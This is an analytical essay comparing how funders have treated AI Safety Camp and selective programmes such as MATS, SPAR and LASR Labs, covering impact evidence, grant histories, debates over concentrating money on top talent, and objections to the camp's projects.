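The reviewer praised the camp for publishing an outside assessment, including its least flattering estimate. Kidd replied that the camp had commissioned one because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that funds MATS, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results, so other donors cannot check them. Kidd first doubted that independent analysis was necessarily better. When others objected, he said he would prefer it from a capable team, but that such a team would need expertise in AI safety strategy, which is hard to hire. That expertise matters for judging the quality of research, but much less for counting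 how many rejected applicants now work in the field.

Another commenter, from global health, suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round, then follow both those admitted and those turned away. Kidd objected that AGI, meaning AI that can do most things people can, may be only a few years away, so every cohort counts. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them accept someone else. Results would also take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also gave points in favour, including that MATS may be choosing badly now and could learn to choose better.

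The objection about mentors is a good reason not to draw the whole cohort by lot, but it is less convincing against a lottery for the last few places among candidates a mentor has already said they would accept. The delay is a weaker reason, since MATS has been running for several years and a trial begun in 2024 would have produced results by now. Comparing near misses from past cohorts would avoid both problems. Nobody would lose a place, and no mentor would have to take a fellow they didn't choose.

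The size of the groups is a harder problem to solve. If 60% of rejected MATS applicants ended up in AI safety anyway, a trial with 100 people in each group could reliably detect an increase only if it reached about 78%. The camp would need far more people because its estimated effect is smaller. To detect a rise from 20% to 28%, roughly the effect Arb estimated, it would need about 440 people in each group, more than the 405 applications it received for its 10th edition.

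## How funders have chosen between the two models

Funders have strongly favoured the expensive, selective programmes, without any study comparing participants with similar people who did not take part. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave MATS about $23.6 million over two years, enough to pay for about 125 camps like AI Safety Camp's 10th edition.

### Who has paid for each programme

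In 2021 AI Safety Camp received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $35,000 from Survival and Flourishing Projects. Ellen wrote on the camp's fundraising page that its worst editions were the 3rd and 4th, which it ran on very little money just before those grants.

Some of AI Safety Camp's funding came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The camp froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors claimed it back, which left three staff without a year's salary. It still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which it could spend only on stipends. In the 9th edition, in early 2024, the camp could therefore pay participants, but its two organisers worked unpaid.

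Small donors rescued AI Safety Camp's 10th edition with $65,500, about a third of its eventual cost. They gave through the crowdfunding site Manifund after the organisers asked for two more weeks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's "speculation grantors", who make smaller and faster awards, added $30,000, but the camp got no main grant. The fund's feedback included the comment "I'm a big believer in this project" and an explanation that about 100 projects had applied and money was tight.

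AI Safety Camp raised $45,115 of its $300,000 goal for the 11th edition. Stipends made up $230,000 of the goal and most of the shortfall. The donations passed $40,000, the level at which the organisers had promised to run 25 projects and pay two people salaries of $30,500 each.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since matched donations to AI Safety Camp. In March 2026 the camp told donors that up to $50,000 of matching money remained available until the end of the month. If donors had used all of it, the camp would have received $100,000 in donations and matching money, less than the $126,000 it wanted for the 12th edition's basic costs.

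MATS has had much larger and steadier support. Before making the two-year grant in May 2025, Open Philanthropy had recommended $2.3 million for the research expenses of the winter 2024–25 cohort alone. If the two years began that May, the grant will last until about May 2027, after the winter cohort finishes.

LASR Labs received £230,010 (about $289,000) from Open Philanthropy, enough to cover 21 stipends at LASR's summer 2026 rate, or roughly one cohort. LASR also benefits from the funding of its host, the London Initiative for Safe AI. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving lists the initiative among her team's biggest grantees, with MATS first. Her team, which funds efforts to bring people into the field, gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

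### The case for concentrating money

When the camp appealed for help in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the researcher Thomas Kwa estimated a greater than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing to fund it. He asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp, then outlined one himself.

Kwa believed that a few researchers produce most of the value. If so, a funder should care about the total value of alumni's research, and Arb's count of new researchers is a poor measure of that. Linsefors agreed that research output is very uneven. She said the camp had some very successful alumni, but she was unsure how many would have succeeded without it.

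The grants won by projects that began at the camp are just as uneven. AI Safety Camp lists about $1.4 million in grants to 11 projects, and two of those projects received 65% of the money. The project that raised the most, on policy proposals for high-risk AI, received $594,000. Open Philanthropy contributed $200,000 of that, more than the camp's entire 10th edition cost. Grants are only a rough measure of value, but the pattern suggests that Kwa's first premise can also support admitting more people. If one participant in a hundred matters more than the rest together, a program that misses that person loses most of its potential value.

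Concentrating money therefore makes sense only if selective programmes can recognise the best people early. Kwa thought those people now went to MATS, the Astra fellowship or straight to residencies at AI companies. Linsefors replied that MATS must sometimes reject people worth accepting, and that some camp participants get into MATS later. Those cases show that someone can become a strong applicant after the camp, but not that the camp was the reason, and MATS did eventually accept them.

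Some evidence suggests that early judgements are unreliable. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers, then rated them again in hindsight. The average hardly changed, but the changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Funders can choose to support only MATS-style programmes without believing that their selection is perfect, although Linsefors claimed otherwise. They only have to believe that the next dollar does more good at MATS. The cost of the 10th camp would have paid for four or five more MATS fellows. Funding them instead would make sense only if these fellows, whom MATS would otherwise have narrowly rejected, would achieve more than a camp of about 150 people.

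Lucius Bushnaq, who works on interpretability at Apollo Research, joined AI Safety Camp in spring 2022 and said MATS could not have replaced it for him. His project continued for two years, first on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and then at Apollo. He thought that without the camp he would probably have found work in AI safety at least a year later, and possibly never. He believed that four of the six people on his team were camp alumni. Bushnaq is a committed supporter who gave the camp €5,000 in its worst year. His edition had more established mentors than later ones, so his account is better evidence for the camp of 2022 than for the current one.

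The third premise is that good mentors are scarce, so programmes should save them for the strongest participants. Kwa worried that the camp might use mentors' time badly. Linsefors answered that the camp hardly uses their time, because anyone can apply to lead a project. Leads don't have to be general mentors, and she said many people were happy to run a project in exchange for extra help with it. I think this answers Kwa's worry well, but it means the camp depends on less experienced leads, whose projects put off its main evaluator.

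Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, argued that funders don't need to settle these questions to support such a cheap programme. Even someone who is 80% confident that only top talent matters, and gives 20% to the wider-net view, should probably think the camp worth running. As a rough calculation, suppose a camp place is worth nothing if only top talent matters, and a MATS place is worth the same on either view. A camp place costs about 1/32 as much, so the two programmes would be equally good value if a camp place were worth about 16% of a MATS place on the wider-net view. That is a fairly low threshold, but the calculation assumes that the camp does no harm, and Barnett worried that some of its projects could.

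Fast progress in AI gives funders another reason to concentrate on people who are nearly ready. One commenter on Bergal's article guessed that half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal replied that many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work within a year. If she is right, fast progress is a weak reason to stop funding beginners, though the slowest may still take too long to become useful.

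### Objections to the camp's projects

Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against a grant, saying he "felt unexcited about almost all the research directions and research leads". He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few. He still thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp, but he thought the research leads had become much weaker since 2021, just as the new format made the camp depend on them more.

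Habryka was judging the camp's people and plans, not objecting to unpaid or part-time work. A camp with different projects might have satisfied him, even with the same hours and no stipends.

Kwa was also concerned about the camp's results, because he found only two papers from 2022 or later on its list, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. Linsefors replied that most of the camp's value comes from what participants learn, and that the list leaves out what alumni publish later. Bushnaq added that the list had only eight papers going back to 2018, so the publication rate had hardly fallen.

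Linsefors replied to Habryka that the camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, so readers should expect to dislike many of them and to disagree about which are good. Participants are adults, she said, and can judge from the plan whether a project is worth their time. Leong, the former lead who praised the weekly meetings, thought this asked too much of people new to the field and wanted stricter filtering. The organisers have moved towards his view, and for the 12th edition they promised "more rigorous evaluation of research assumptions" when people apply.

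Habryka's judgement was a forecast, and later results partly test it. He was probably assessing the 8th camp, in 2023, which produced the policy project that later raised $594,000. Funders who would not have paid for a whole camp were willing to pay for its best result. However, he may have liked that project, and one success among many projects doesn't prove him wrong about the rest.

Refusals from several funders may also not have been fully independent. According to AI Safety Camp, the same evaluator assessed it for both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Habryka himself agreed with Bushnaq that failing to get funding is only weak evidence against a project.

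Barnett had a different objection to the stream of projects to stop or pause AI. Three of the four such projects in the 9th edition were about communication, politics or advocacy. He feared they could make people in AI safety look "crazy, uninformed, or careless", and that newcomers might not realise how unusual the views behind them were. For example, he would have preferred a report on how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies from using their data, rather than an attempt to organise a coalition.

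Ellen replied that each project had a narrow scope. One supported legal action by artists and writers under existing law, and another assessed possible messages to Congress without sending any. Ellen had doubts about the Congress project and let it go ahead only if its lead could recruit people with policy communication expertise, which the lead did.

Austin Chen of Manifund, who gave $1,000 to the 11th edition, was reluctant to give much more partly because of this stream. He disliked the polarisation it might cause and leaned towards thinking that "AGI sooner would be good". A donor who wants AI development to slow down would see the stream as a reason to give. The camp appeals directly to such donors and plans to do more of this work in the 12th edition.

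Stop and pause projects made up only about one in six projects in 2024 and 2025. The organisers had also offered to earmark donations for whatever a donor wanted, so a funder who objected to this stream could have paid for the other one. Earmarking would not fully remove the objection, since the two streams share a name and an application process. Still, the small share of projects and the offer to earmark suggest that the stop and pause stream alone cannot explain why large funders stayed away.

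Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the camp "the gold standard for this type of thing" in November 2024 and said he would start there if he were to back a talent programme.

### SPAR, a part-time programme that funders do support

We can use SPAR to test whether large funders object to part-time, remote work in itself. It lasts three months, like the camp, and participants choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week. Its organiser, Kairos, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, more than twice the May 2025 grant to MATS (Kairos, 2026).

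SPAR does not appear to pay its participants. SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* described the spring 2025 programme as "a virtual, part-time, volunteer research program". A year later, SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* listed mentorship, research experience and a chance at prizes, which had totalled $7,000 the year before, but no stipend. Coefficient Giving therefore seems willing to fund an organisation whose main research programme is unpaid.

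The $50 million covers SPAR and Kairos's other work, which includes support for university groups, in-person workshops, a residency and a planned incubator for new organisations. Kairos regards short in-person workshops as one of the best ways to get people to change career, so the funding is weak evidence that funders prefer remote work to other approaches. For SPAR, Kairos plans to hire research managers and spend more freely on things such as computing power. Its announcement does not mention stipends.

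SPAR also looks for more experienced project leads than the camp does. According to its *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, it wants mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar, while one year of a PhD can be enough at the camp. Williams, the former camp lead who doubted the value of stipends, thought he would probably have been too inexperienced for SPAR. The camp accepted him largely on the strength of his idea, and two of his team members went on to focus on AI safety. The camp exists to find people like him, but a cautious funder might hesitate to back them as project leads.

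Applications to SPAR have also risen quickly, from 2,400 to 6,000 per round in six months. SPAR expected to take well over 500 people in the latest round, or roughly one in twelve applicants, so it is now probably harder to get into than the camp. Kairos, like Kwa, assumes that a few people produce most of the value, and it pays particular attention to about the top tenth of SPAR participants. It has chosen to admit hundreds of people and look for the best among them, which is close to Linsefors's argument for the camp.

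### Money, mentors or jobs

Bergal's article gives no cost per MATS place, but it has some evidence about the programme's value. In her team's 2023 survey of 329 people working on, or likely to work on, catastrophic risks, only six named MATS among the four biggest influences on their careers, while 82 named a university group. The camp is not in the published list, whose least-mentioned entries had five votes. The survey is weak evidence about either programme today, because it mainly covers 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new, and Bergal's team recruited some respondents through organisations it funds.

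Bergal thinks programmes can be worth funding even if they aren't elite. In her experience, programmes and events can have a sizeable effect "even if they don't meet an exceedingly high-quality bar". This seems to support the case for funding the camp.

Grantmakers say money is no longer the main constraint. In December 2025, lukeprog wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that Coefficient Giving and other funders lacked promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but have too few people to find and check projects for them.

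People who run training programmes describe other shortages. In its 11th-edition fundraiser, AI Safety Camp said the field was short of money for salaries and of people to manage organisations. Kairos argues that generalists are now scarcer than researchers. Weronika Żurek reviewed the field's shortages and listed senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers. She estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. If there are too few jobs for them, training more junior researchers is less valuable at both the camp and MATS.

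The shortage of grantmakers may explain the camp's position better than any objection to its model. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year, or about $15,000 per working hour. At that rate, the 12th edition's basic budget would justify about eight hours of a grantmaker's time, and reading the plans for 27 projects by little-known leads could easily take longer. One large grant to MATS or Kairos takes far less checking per dollar. The camp's organisers have admitted spending little time getting to know funders. When they sought money for the 10th edition, the evaluator who knew their work was too busy to look.
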